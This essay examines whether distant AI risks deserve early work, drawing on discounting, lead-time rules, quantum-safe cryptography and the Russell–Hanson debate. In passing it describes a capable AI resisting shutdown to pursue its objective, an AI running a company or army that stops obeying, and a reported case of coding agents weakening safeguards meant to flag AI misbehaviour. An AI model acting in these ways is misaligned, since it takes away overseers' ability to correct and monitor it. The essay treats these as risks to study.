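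Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about how much effort it would take to keep dangerous AI abilities out of circulation. To limit the spread of nuclear weapons, governments needed a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan say rivals, especially governments, can match the most advanced systems within months. They expect any attempt to contain these abilities to need ever stricter controls.

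The American government has tried to restrict a useful technology before. It feared that criminals would use encryption software to hide their messages, so it controlled exports of the software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. Resilience would have no such side effects. It could include paying experts to find security flaws, helping hospitals and schools defend their computers, and checking orders for biological materials more carefully.

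When officials cannot tell whether a danger is real, this argument gives them strong reason to hesitate before imposing large losses on people because of it. But discussion and cheap research impose no such losses. Governments cannot reduce uncertainty about a danger unless somebody studies it, and they can build better defences if somebody has thought about what an attacker might do.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to objecting to discussion of problems that cannot be evaluated when they decline to look beyond the world they describe. Their comparison with electricity is not quite fair, because nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution was trying to build a power station. Leading AI companies are openly trying to build AI that speeds up AI research, so discussing where that might lead does not require guessing at an invention nobody has thought of.

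### Are some risks too speculative or too distant?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Part of the disagreement is about what makes a risk speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when it may really be zero and more research or observation could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor say nuclear war is different because the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it. They class a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals as speculative.

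The AI Futures Project doubts this distinction because skilled forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the whole future would put the probability of either danger at 0% or 100%, but everyone else has to start from an uncertain estimate and adjust it. The AI Futures Project thinks this is harder for AI but not different in kind.

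It also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either. This seems right, and it makes their standard awkward to apply, because discussing only dangers with well-founded probabilities would mean dropping many of the nearer problems that the standard was supposed to protect.

The AI Futures Project argues that setting speculative risks aside would be dangerous even if the distinction were sound. It gives the example of COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new virus. Some people saw how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world does not usually change so quickly. The AI Futures Project says the second group made the common mistake of being very uncertain about a danger but acting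 as if they were certain of safety.

The Covid example is a good reply to people who demand certainty, but it does not fully answer the objection about problems that cannot be evaluated, because by March 2020 scientists had a real virus to study, case numbers to count and earlier pandemics to compare it with. The people who worried about Covid also turned out to be right. The AI Futures Project mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a case where the worriers were wrong.

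Narayanan and Kapoor themselves define a speculative risk as one that research might be able to confirm or rule out. Astronomers resolved the question about YR4 because they kept watching it, and they could not have done so if they had dismissed a 2% chance as too speculative to discuss. If AI catastrophe is speculative in the same sense, that is a reason to study it.

The two groups also disagree about how soon AI will transform the world. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for whatever follows the world they describe. The AI Futures Project guesses from the comparison with electricity that they mean roughly 50 to 100 years. It expects the transformation much sooner, but asks what people should do if a crisis really is 25, 50, 100 or 200 years away.

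The AI Futures Project bases its answer on regret about past decisions. People today wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less money and prescribed fewer antibiotics. The project accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, which makes early work on them less valuable. But it denies that this reduction is "infinitely large", and concludes that some basic precautions can still be worthwhile.

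These examples show that delay can be harmful, but earlier generations understood most of those problems well. Anyone could see that a growing city would need houses. It is harder to know whether people gain anything from discussing a problem they do not yet understand, and whether the gain is worth the effort.

### Does the discussion distract people?

Critics most often object that such discussion is a distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical analysis, treats this as one of three common arguments against concern about AI wiping out humanity or permanently ruining its future. Critics such as the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have made the argument in the popular press, but academics have seldom examined it closely.

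The distraction argument depends on a factual claim, that attention to distant problems reduces attention to near ones, and a moral claim, that the lost attention would have done more good. Even if the factual claim were true, someone who thought the distant problem more important could welcome the change.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the factual claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

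This is good evidence that people can start worrying about one thing without worrying less about another. But time and space are more limited than worry. If a parliamentary committee has three hours for AI and spends two of them on superintelligence, it has one hour left for all other AI issues. An experiment using headlines cannot measure how often that happens.

The AI Futures Project estimates that papers at major AI conferences on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic loss of control by at least ten to one. Microsoft reported having over 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, while the project roughly estimates that about 125 people across all companies were working to prevent AI catastrophe. The project has an interest in the answer, and its figure of 125 rests on an old projection. But the gap is so wide that distant problems can hardly dominate the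 field.

Discussing some problems can still distract people from others. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* criticizes the ethics of brain science for giving much of its attention to speculative scenarios. King and colleagues describe a case from research on stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. Ethicists spent so much time on the moral status of embryos that they neglected whether donors had given proper consent, whether researchers were exploiting women and who owned the resulting cells. But scientists were already destroying embryos, so the topic that crowded out the others was itself a current one, and a ban on discussing distant problems would not have helped.

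### Do early warnings wear out?

Robin Hanson has raised a different worry, that early warnings may lead the public to ignore later ones. If experts announce a danger and nothing happens for thirty years, people may not listen when the danger is close. On this argument, early discussion could leave society worse prepared than silence would.

The worry is plausible because even a well-judged warning usually looks wrong afterwards. If a town tells its residents to leave whenever there is a 10% chance of a flood, and its estimates are accurate, about nine in ten warnings will be followed by no flood. The officials have made no mistake, but after five evacuations without a flood, many residents will probably stay at home.

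Unfulfilled promises may do similar damage. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the American government's human genome institute, predicted that by 2010 doctors would prescribe preventive drugs based on a patient's genes. Medicine had not reached that point by 2010. King and colleagues argue that such broken promises undermine trust in science. People could lose trust in AI researchers in the same way.

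How much damage a warning does probably depends on what is predicted. Someone who says that AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 can be plainly wrong in January 2026, but a warning in 2026 that a problem may arrive in about fifty years is not a false alarm if nothing has happened by 2036. The danger comes when people make a distant problem sound close to get attention, which Nordmann also disliked.

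Hanson's worry also applies mainly to warnings addressed to the public. A few specialists can discuss a problem in journals for decades without asking anyone else to do anything. Hanson himself wanted a few people to keep track of distant problems, and they could hardly raise the alarm without talking about those problems.

### How discussion can make a problem easier to evaluate

Grey goo was one of the worst cases of speculation, but people eventually learned something from it. In 1986 nobody knew whether manufacturing at the scale of atoms could exist without the risk. By 2004 Drexler, the technology's best-known advocate, had accepted that it did not require machines that copied themselves, and no one had needed to build such a machine to find this out. As King and colleagues report, this meant that governments could avoid the danger by prohibiting self-copying machines.

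The discussion also frightened the public, annoyed researchers and may have delayed work on whether real nanoparticles were toxic. A smaller, more technical discussion might have reached the same answer with less trouble.

Some questions do come too early. De Jong (2025) argues in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that this is true of detailed ethical questions, though never of ethics as such, and suggests matching the questions to the maturity of the technology. De Jong measures maturity on a nine-point scale devised by NASA, which runs from basic research to a product on the market.

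While a technology is still an idea, people can ask what it is for, who is promoting it and what their promises assume. Once there is a prototype, they can ask about particular designs and uses, and once the technology is in use, they can study its actual effects. In the case of AI, people in 1990 could have discussed whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions, but not how to test a particular chatbot.

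Grunwald draws a similar line, but would call the early work "explorative philosophy" rather than applied ethics. The label matters because it makes clear that the results are not advice about what to do now. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues for doing such work anyway because speculation can bring up questions and values that people would otherwise miss.

De Jong makes an exception for potentially catastrophic technologies, whose consequences people may need to ask about much earlier than usual. One example is a large quantum computer, which could break the codes that protect much of the world's data. De Jong put quantum computing in the bottom third of the scale in 2025, but the threat was already specific enough to discuss. Even then, de Jong wants some sign that the technology is feasible before people go into detail.

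The Human Genome Project shows that early discussion can help even when the predicted dates are wrong. The project set aside 5% of its budget for work on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetic knowledge, including how employers and insurers might use people's genetic information. The medical revolution that Collins expected by 2010 did not come on time, but according to King and colleagues, the early work still helped people draw up suitable guidelines and laws.

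## Does a later date make a problem less worth working on?

Even if people ought to discuss distant AI problems, they may have good reason to put more effort into near ones, as the near-horizon view recommends. A later date could make a solution less valuable, because the benefit comes later, or it could make it safe to start work on the problem later.

### How much a discount rate takes away

Economists compare benefits at different dates with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they count a later benefit as worth less than the same benefit today. At a yearly rate *r*, they multiply a benefit *t* years away by a discount factor:

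1 ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ

The reduction compounds, so small differences between rates become large over decades.

| Yearly rate | Factor after 5 years | Factor after 50 years | Factor after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Suppose two problems would do equal harm, one in five years and the other in fifty. Preventing the nearer one is worth about 5% more at an annual discount rate of 0.1%, and nine times as much at a rate of 5%.

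Economists have used rates across much of this range. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, reports that Nicholas Stern used 1.4% and William Nordhaus 5% to calculate how much the world should spend on preventing global warming. They reached very different answers, and she traces the disagreement almost entirely to the two rates. Stern counted a benefit fifty years away at half its value, and Nordhaus counted it at less than a tenth.

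### Growing wealth and the chance of catastrophe

There are three main reasons to count later benefits for less. People may be richer by then, a catastrophe may have made the work pointless, or people may care less about what happens later simply because it is later, which economists call pure time preference.

Wealth matters because an extra £100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Greaves describes a test of how much more. Imagine moving money from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000 in a leaky bucket, so that some of it disappears on the way. A person who would accept a loss of up to 60%, but no more, thinks that the value of extra money falls in proportion as people get richer. Economists write this as η = 1, and a higher η means that the value falls faster. They then combine η with the yearly growth of consumption, *g*, and the rate of pure time preference, δ, in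 the Ramsey equation:

discount rate = δ + (η × *g*)

Stern's figures were 0.1% + (1 × 1.3%) = 1.4%, and Nordhaus's were 1% + (2 × 2%) = 5%. Most of each rate therefore came from the assumption that people will be richer.

That assumption supports discounting money but gives little reason to discount lives, since someone who earns three times as much as their grandparents did does not mind dying any less. Growth also may not continue. If an AI problem left most people poorer than they are today, extra money would be worth more to them than it is to people now, and the wealth part of the rate would become negative. As Greaves points out, the standard method is also meant for small changes to an otherwise fixed future, whereas some AI problems would change the whole future. Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, concludes that over such long periods a discount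 rate is at best a poor proxy for what people should care about.

The chance of catastrophe applies to lives as well as money. If humanity dies out in 2050, research on a problem due in 2076 will have been wasted. Stern used 0.1% a year to allow for this kind of risk, which implies a 95% chance that people will still be around in fifty years.

Only some disasters belong in this calculation. A war that held up AI research for twenty years would not, because it would only delay the problem, and the early work would still be useful when the problem came.

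### Should people care less about what happens later?

Pure time preference is harder to defend, because it reduces the value of a benefit just because it comes later, even if the people who receive it are no richer and are certain to exist. At a rate of 1% a year, three deaths today count as much as about five deaths in fifty years.

The main argument against giving a problem less weight because it comes later is that people should be impartial. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache. If the person and the pain are the same, it is hard to see why the year should matter.

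Pure time preference also has odd results. If people applied the 1% rate to the past, one death in 1526 would count as much as about 145 deaths today. If they applied it only to the future, they would sometimes make choices they knew they would regret. Greaves imagines Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but discounts his future enjoyment by 60% a day. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he no longer cares more about Tuesday, so he wishes he had chosen two.

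Defenders reply that morality does not require complete impartiality. Parents may spend more on their own children than on strangers, and the economist Kenneth Arrow thought the living could similarly favour themselves over later generations. Critics answer that parents can favour their own children while accepting that a stranger's headache is just as bad as their child's.

Arrow also calculated that, on some plausible assumptions, a society with no pure time preference would have to save over two-thirds of its income for richer future generations. Other economists avoid this conclusion by using a higher η, which gives less weight to benefits for richer people and lets them keep pure time preference at zero. Arrow's calculation is a strong argument against sacrificing almost everything for the future, but research on distant AI problems takes far less than two-thirds of a society's income.

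Some people would leave the decision to the public. Most people discount their own futures, so perhaps a democratic government should do the same. But many of the people who would face a problem in 2076 are too young to vote or have not been born.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that someone unsure which of two discount rates is right should average the discount factors rather than the rates. If 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right, the average factor over fifty years is about 0.35, which is equivalent to a rate of 2.1%. Over longer periods the equivalent rate falls towards 1%, because the 5% factor becomes negligible. This would favour distant problems, but another economist, Christian Gollier, found that averaging values at the later date makes the rate rise over time instead. Greaves notes that Weitzman never gave a fundamental justification for his method, so uncertainty about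 the rate does not clearly favour either side.

For a danger to people's lives, the wealth part of the discount rate mostly does not apply. Adding Stern's 0.1% for catastrophe to Nordhaus's 1% for pure time preference gives 1.1% a year, which reduces the weight of a harm fifty years away to about 0.58 of its weight today. At that rate, a problem that would kill two million people in fifty years still matters more than one that would kill a million today. Discounting at rates like this cannot make the date outweigh every other feature of a problem, as the near-horizon view requires.

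### Counting only people who are alive today

Some people hold that only those who already exist should count. On this view, a problem in 2076 still matters, though much less than a near one, because many people alive today will still be alive then. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) cites a worldwide life expectancy at birth of about 73 years and a median age of a little over 30. As a rough estimate from these figures, people younger than about 23 can expect to be alive in fifty years. They make up over a third of the world's population, or around three billion people. They will be between 50 and 73 by then, so each would lose fewer years of life in a fatal catastrophe than in one in 2031.

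Bostrom uses the view to ask a different question, which is when superintelligence should arrive if people could choose the date. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could stop ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately had a probability *x* of killing everyone, it would still increase people's life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

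This is true for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. But about 170,000 people die every day, and on this view those deaths count against waiting. In most of Bostrom's simpler models, the best delay is less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. A 3% discount rate favours a later launch if superintelligence only makes life longer, because the extra centuries count for less, but it can favour an earlier launch if superintelligence also makes life much better.

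Bostrom leaves future generations out of these models. He showed in earlier work that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. The models still give people who count only the living a reason to want safety research done early. The safer the first superintelligent systems are, the less time people have to wait for them, and the fewer people die while waiting.

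### When does work have to begin?

A problem can be worth solving and still not need any work this year. Suppose it will arrive in *H* years and has a lead time of *L* years. Someone who waits *w* years before starting will finish after *w* + *L* years, so they will be in time only if

*w* + *L* ≤ *H*, which means *w* ≤ *H* − *L*

The longest safe wait is the horizon minus the lead time. If the two are equal, work has to begin now, and if the lead time is longer, the work can't be finished in time. The couple expect the road in ten years and need seven to grow the hedge, so they can wait three years before planting.

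This rule can reverse the order that the near-horizon view recommends. A five-year problem with a lead time of two years can wait three years, but a fifty-year problem with a lead time of forty-nine years can wait only one, so people have to start on the distant problem first.

People should not wait that long if the date is uncertain. The hedge takes seven years to grow, and the couple gave the road a 50% chance of arriving within ten, so if they wait the full three years to plant, they have a 50% chance of being too late. They gave the road a 10% chance of arriving within four years. If the risk rises steadily between their two estimates and they plant today, there is about a 30% chance that the road will arrive before the hedge is tall enough. To lower that chance further, they would need a faster-growing hedge.

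The rule gives a starting date but not how much effort a problem needs. One problem might need a single person for forty years, while another might need a thousand people for two.

### Encryption and quantum computers

Cryptographers already plan this way for quantum computers that can break today's codes. Michele Mosca (2015) warned in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations would have to replace those codes before anyone built such a machine, and even sooner if their data had to stay secret for a long time. Attackers can copy a coded message today, store it, and read it once they have the right computer.

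Mosca's inequality compares three numbers:

- *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- *y* is the number of years needed to change the systems.
- *z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old codes.

If *x* + *y* > *z*, the change to new codes is already late. People will keep sending messages in the old codes during the *y* years the change takes, and the last of those messages must stay secret for another *x* years. The quantum computer will arrive in *z* years, before that period ends.

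A clinic that has to keep its patients' records private for ten years has an *x* of 10. The software industry group SAFECode says that replacing a single encryption method has usually taken ten years or more, so *y* might also be 10. To estimate *z*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, and the answers implied a 51% to 70% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within fifteen years. If *z* is 15, then *x* + *y* exceeds it by five, and the clinic is five years late in starting to replace its encryption.

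A clinic that starts switching codes in 2026 will finish in 2036. It has to keep the last records sent in the old code private until 2046, but the quantum computer arrives in 2041. Anyone who copied records sent after 2031 could read them too soon. To avoid this, the clinic should have started in 2021.

The clinic has more time to replace its digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. A signature contains no secret that must be kept for years, so *x* is zero and the clinic has five years to spare. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* also says that encryption is already under threat because attackers can store messages, whereas signatures only have to change before the quantum computer arrives.

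The same reasoning applies outside computing. A town that builds houses to last eighty years has to think about floods eighty years away, even if it could raise the sea wall in five years.

Before organisations could replace the old codes, cryptographers had to develop new ones. The American standards agency NIST took eight years to produce the first set, which it published in 2024. Another ten years to put them into use would make the lead time eighteen years. It may be longer, because a contributor to the mailing-list thread *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* cited a NIST estimate that moving from a standard to full use can take twenty years. The contributor also thought that NIST should have picked the most promising codes sooner instead of holding such a long competition, so some of the lead time may have been avoidable.

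Meanwhile, the expected date of a code-breaking quantum computer has moved closer. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, put the chance of one within ten years at 19% to 34%. A year later, their range was 28% to 49%. In spring 2026, Google found a much better method of breaking one widely used kind of code. According to the internet company Cloudflare, Oratomic estimated on the same day that a machine with only 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a code of that kind. Google set itself a 2029 deadline for replacing its own codes.

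In June 2026 the American government ordered its agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 or 2031, depending on what the cryptography is used for. NIST warned that these deadlines "leave little margin" (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). If NIST had waited until 2026 to begin its eight years of work on the new cryptography, it would have finished around 2034, after both deadlines, and agencies would still have had to replace their systems.

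But cryptographers had two advantages that AI researchers may not have with superintelligence. In 2015 Mosca could already say which codes a quantum computer would break, and engineers could estimate how long a replacement would take because they had replaced codes before.

### An asteroid, some aliens and the year 1500

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robin Hanson drew opposite conclusions about starting early. Russell's October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied to Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars. Russell imagined astronomers finding a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, fifty years later. He argued that governments would start an emergency project immediately rather than wait until 2068, because they could not know in advance how long a solution would take.

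Russell also thought Ng's comparison was misleading, because nobody was trying to send billions of people to Mars, while companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought AI development was more like a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines aliens emailing humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years. As Henshall recounts in a *TIME* profile, the aliens get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

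Russell argued for starting early because of the lead time, even though he didn't think superintelligence was close. His own timeline was about eighty years, longer than most AI researchers', and he thought several major breakthroughs were still missing.

Hanson answered in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 review of the book on Overcoming Bias. He thought the asteroid was the wrong comparison, because astronomers know what an asteroid is and what it will do. He thought Russell's warning was more like being told that some "thing" would "interact" with people one day, and that people would know much more about it a decade beforehand. He also compared it to a warning in 1500 about nuclear weapons, when it was far too early to do much about them. In such cases, he wrote, it is usually best to build up general resources and wait.

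| Comparison | Date | Form of the problem | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid due in 2069 | Known | Known | Uncertain, but engineers could list the steps |
| Quantum computer that breaks codes | Uncertain | Known | About ten to twenty years once new codes exist |
| Aliens due in 30 to 50 years | Roughly known | Mostly unknown | Unknown |
| Nuclear weapons, as seen from 1500 | Unknown | Unknown | Impossible to estimate |

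Russell and Hanson disagree partly about whether anyone knows what form the problem will take. Russell thinks the essential part is already clear. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, but they cannot specify everything people care about. A very capable machine would still pursue that objective, and it would resist being switched off because it could not achieve the objective while off. He points to social media algorithms that were meant to increase clicks and learned to do so by changing what people liked.

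Hanson thinks people do not know even roughly how such distant systems will be organised. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer, suggested that advanced AI might consist of many small services, none of which acts on the whole world. A safeguard designed for one enormous machine might then be useless.

Russell's example suggests that the comparison with the year 1500 is unfair. Researchers can already study machines that pursue a badly chosen objective, while nobody in 1500 could study even a small nuclear explosion. But researchers may not learn how to prevent the severe version of a problem by studying a mild one, so Hanson could still be right that the most useful work has to wait.

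They also disagree about what to do when nobody can estimate the lead time. Russell would start immediately in case it is long. On its own, this argument would justify starting immediately on every unsolved problem, including nuclear weapons in 1500, because nobody knows exactly how long any of them will take. Russell therefore also needs to be right about the form of the problem, so that there is useful work to start.

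Hanson's advice has the opposite weakness, because learning much more a decade beforehand is enough only if people can find a solution and put it into use within ten years. He complains that Russell wants a huge and expensive change in how the whole field builds AI, but such a change would probably take a long time. Even replacing some codes, a smaller job, takes about eighteen years. If the task is as big as Hanson thinks, leaving it until the last decade seems less sensible.

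The size of the change does support Hanson in another way. Russell approvingly quoted the writer Scott Alexander's remark that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people working on the early stages of the problem. Hanson had already accepted that much, but he noticed that Russell was asking to rebuild the entire field. Rebuilding it around the wrong solution would waste far more than a few salaries, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence first.

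By 2023, when he spoke to Henshall, Russell was also more worried about the date. He said that what mattered was whether general-purpose AI or a way of making it safe would come first, and he had come to think that the AI was much more likely to. The last decade before general AI will begin in 2040 if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the last decade before that began in 2017, three years before Hanson advised people to wait.

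## What is gained by leaving the work until later?

The horizon and the lead time determine the latest safe date to start work, but not whether people should wait until then. The couple could plant their hedge today and have it ready three years before they expect the road. But they might prefer to wait if the nursery will soon sell a faster-growing hedge, or if the council is about to publish its plans.

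### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson has made a general case for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview he gave the research group in September 2019, he agreed that AI would be a large part of the world when it came and would then deserve a good deal of effort. But he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that people should put off most of the work. His reasons were roughly these:

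1. People will know more later, including how AI systems are built, who buys them and on what terms.
2. Money that people save now can grow, so they will have more to spend later.
3. People usually do useful safety work on concrete designs, and seldom on abstract descriptions of systems that nobody has designed.
4. Therefore people should wait until a problem appears in a substantial form, unless they have a special reason to act early.

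He allowed that there could be special reasons not to wait. People might face an important choice early on, or AI might improve so suddenly that nobody could react in time, although he thought this unlikely.

Hanson's interviewers suggested field building, which means training people and creating institutions so that others can do more work later. He asked them to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought people should wait to build a field until just before they need it, so anyone who wants to start now has to show that building the field will take roughly as long as the time left. This is close to the lead-time rule.

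In his blog post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson compared AI with energy and transport. Many competing firms supply those, the technology improves gradually, and people mostly deal with problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, he wrote, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or an army could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies, but owners and governments already know how to deal with managers and generals who stop obeying them. For cars and planes, he thought liability insurance was enough.

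The taxi firm's case shows why detail helps, since it is hard to write a good test for a scheduler before knowing how schedulers go wrong. But the firm could learn from its scheduler's mistakes because they did nothing worse than make passengers miss their trains. Insurance has a similar limit, as no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of its customers.

Hanson also wrote in 2022 that no machine learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. This fell far short of a coup, and the company noticed, as Hanson would have expected. But coding agents are now concrete systems doing concrete tasks, so by his standard it is no longer too early to work on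 controlling them. His advice still applies to kinds of AI that nobody has designed.

### Can people save up researchers?

Hanson's point about money is separate from discounting, which makes a later solution worth less. Hanson argues that the money buys more of the solution later, while the solution's value stays the same.

Suppose a donor has £1 million, enough to hire ten researchers for a year at £100,000 each. If the donor invests it for fifty years at 5% a year above inflation, it will grow to about £11.5 million. If salaries rise by 2% a year, they will reach about £269,000, and the donor will be able to hire 43 researchers instead of ten. After only ten years of saving, the donor could hire 13. The return on saving is therefore a much stronger reason to put off work on a fifty-year problem than on a ten-year one.

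Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected to this in the 2019 forum thread where Hanson offered to bet against Christiano's forecasts. Dai said AI safety was shorter of talent than of money, and that talent cannot be saved, because a researcher who does something else this year does not add to the number of researchers later. A donor can save money, but Dai expected others to provide plenty once the danger was clearer, and thought it would be as hard then as now to turn money into qualified researchers. If he was right, the donor's £11.5 million would join a large pool and achieve little.

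Hanson answered that people must be able to move something, whether they call it resources or talent, or there would be nothing to discuss. Dai agreed that donors and researchers could switch to other good causes today. But that is a reason to prefer those causes, and it would not increase the number of researchers in 2060.

More effort arrived at OpenAI once a problem was visible, which fits both men's expectations. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise in any research area the company tracked. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff transfers, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. But an AI company can quickly move AI researchers between projects, and finding people would take longer if the problem needed specialists nobody had trained.

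### Keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of wild land, explained why uncertainty can be a reason to delay an irreversible decision. People who wait a year to decide whether to flood a valley can still choose either option, but they cannot restore the valley once they flood it.

A two-period example shows how this works. Suppose a dam would earn £10 million in the first period, after which people will find out whether the valley contains anything worth keeping. There is a 50% chance that it does. If so, the dam causes a loss of £40 million. If not, the dam earns another £50 million.

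| Decision | Valley not worth keeping | Valley worth keeping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | £60 million | −£30 million | £15 million |
| Wait, then decide | £50 million | £0 | £25 million |
| Never build | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Waiting is better than building now, though a planner who forgot about the coming news would build, because £15 million is better than nothing. Waiting gives up the £10 million that the dam would have earned in the first period, but it removes a 50% chance of losing £40 million, and removing that risk is worth £20 million. That £20 million is the *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

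Option value strengthens Hanson's case against rebuilding the whole field of AI, because governments that made every company adopt one safety method would find the decision hard to reverse. It is not a reason to delay research, because research leaves everyone free to choose another method. In the example, the news about the valley arrives by itself, but in real life somebody has to survey it, so option value is a poor reason to delay the survey even though it is a good reason to delay the dam.

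Waiting is sometimes irreversible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger will do £100 million of harm unless people stop it. A defence costs £10 million and is certain to work if people start now. If they wait, they will find out whether the danger is real before paying, but the defence may come too late.

If a late defence always works, waiting costs only £5 million on average, because people pay for the defence only half the time. Each ten-percentage-point drop in the chance that a late defence works adds £5 million to the average cost. Waiting is therefore cheaper only if a late defence has more than a 90% chance of working.

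This overstates the case for early work, which may fail because nobody yet knows what form the problem will take. With the same figures, people who can try only once should wait unless a late attempt is more than ten percentage points less likely to succeed than an early one. For example, if an early attempt has a 15% chance of success, they should wait as long as a late one has more than a 5% chance.

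This margin shrinks as the possible harm grows. If the danger would do £10 billion of harm, the margin falls from ten points to a tenth of a point. The money saved by waiting then hardly matters, and people should start whenever they are most likely to succeed. Waiting is therefore justified only if it brings better knowledge or better tools.

### Waiting for a faster computer

In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona's observatory worked out, half as a joke, how long a scientist with a fixed budget should wait before buying a computer. Their paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumes that the speed this budget can buy doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law.

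Suppose the calculation would take *N* months on a computer bought today. If the scientist waits *s* months before buying, the new computer will be 2^(*s*/18) times as fast, so

total time = *s* + *N* ÷ 2^(*s*/18)

Waiting one month adds a month to the total but cuts the running time by about 3.8%, because computers will be slightly faster. On a 10-month calculation, that saves about 0.4 months, so the scientist should start now. On a 40-month calculation, it saves 1.5 months, so waiting gives an earlier finish. Setting the slope of the formula to zero at *s* = 0 puts the threshold at *N* = 18 ÷ ln 2, or 26.0 months, where the 3.8% saving is about one month.

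If a calculation would take *N* months on today's computers, and *N* is more than 26, the scientist should wait until a new computer could finish it in 26 months, and then begin. The best wait is 26 × ln(*N* ÷ 26) months.

| Time on today's computer | Best wait | Total time, including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | None | 20 months |
| 41 months | 12 months | 38 months |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
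| 50 years | 6.8 years | 9 years |

Gottbrath and colleagues suggest spending the wait at the beach. By the time a scientist who waited had finished the fifty-year calculation, one who had started it at once would still have 41 years to go.

Research differs from this calculation. The scientist knows the value of *N*, but researchers rarely know how long a problem will take, so they cannot tell whether it is above the threshold. A half-finished research project also often shows which questions to ask next, whereas a half-finished computation may be worth nothing. Someone who spends seven years waiting for a better computer does not learn what those questions are.

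Computers also get faster whether or not this scientist buys one, but a small field's methods don't improve if everyone in it waits. Even for computers, the trend may stop. *Simulations* (2012), which sets out the same calculation, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

Better tools may not speed up every part of a project. Suppose a ten-year project includes 30 months of work that no tool can speed up, such as negotiating a treaty, and other work that would take 90 months today but gets faster every year as computers improve. A team that waits for the best moment and then does everything will finish after about 88 months. If it can do the slow part first, while the tools improve, it will finish after about 58. Even people who are right to wait for better tools should therefore spend the wait on work the tools will not speed up, as long as that work does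 not depend on the other parts.

### AI that does research

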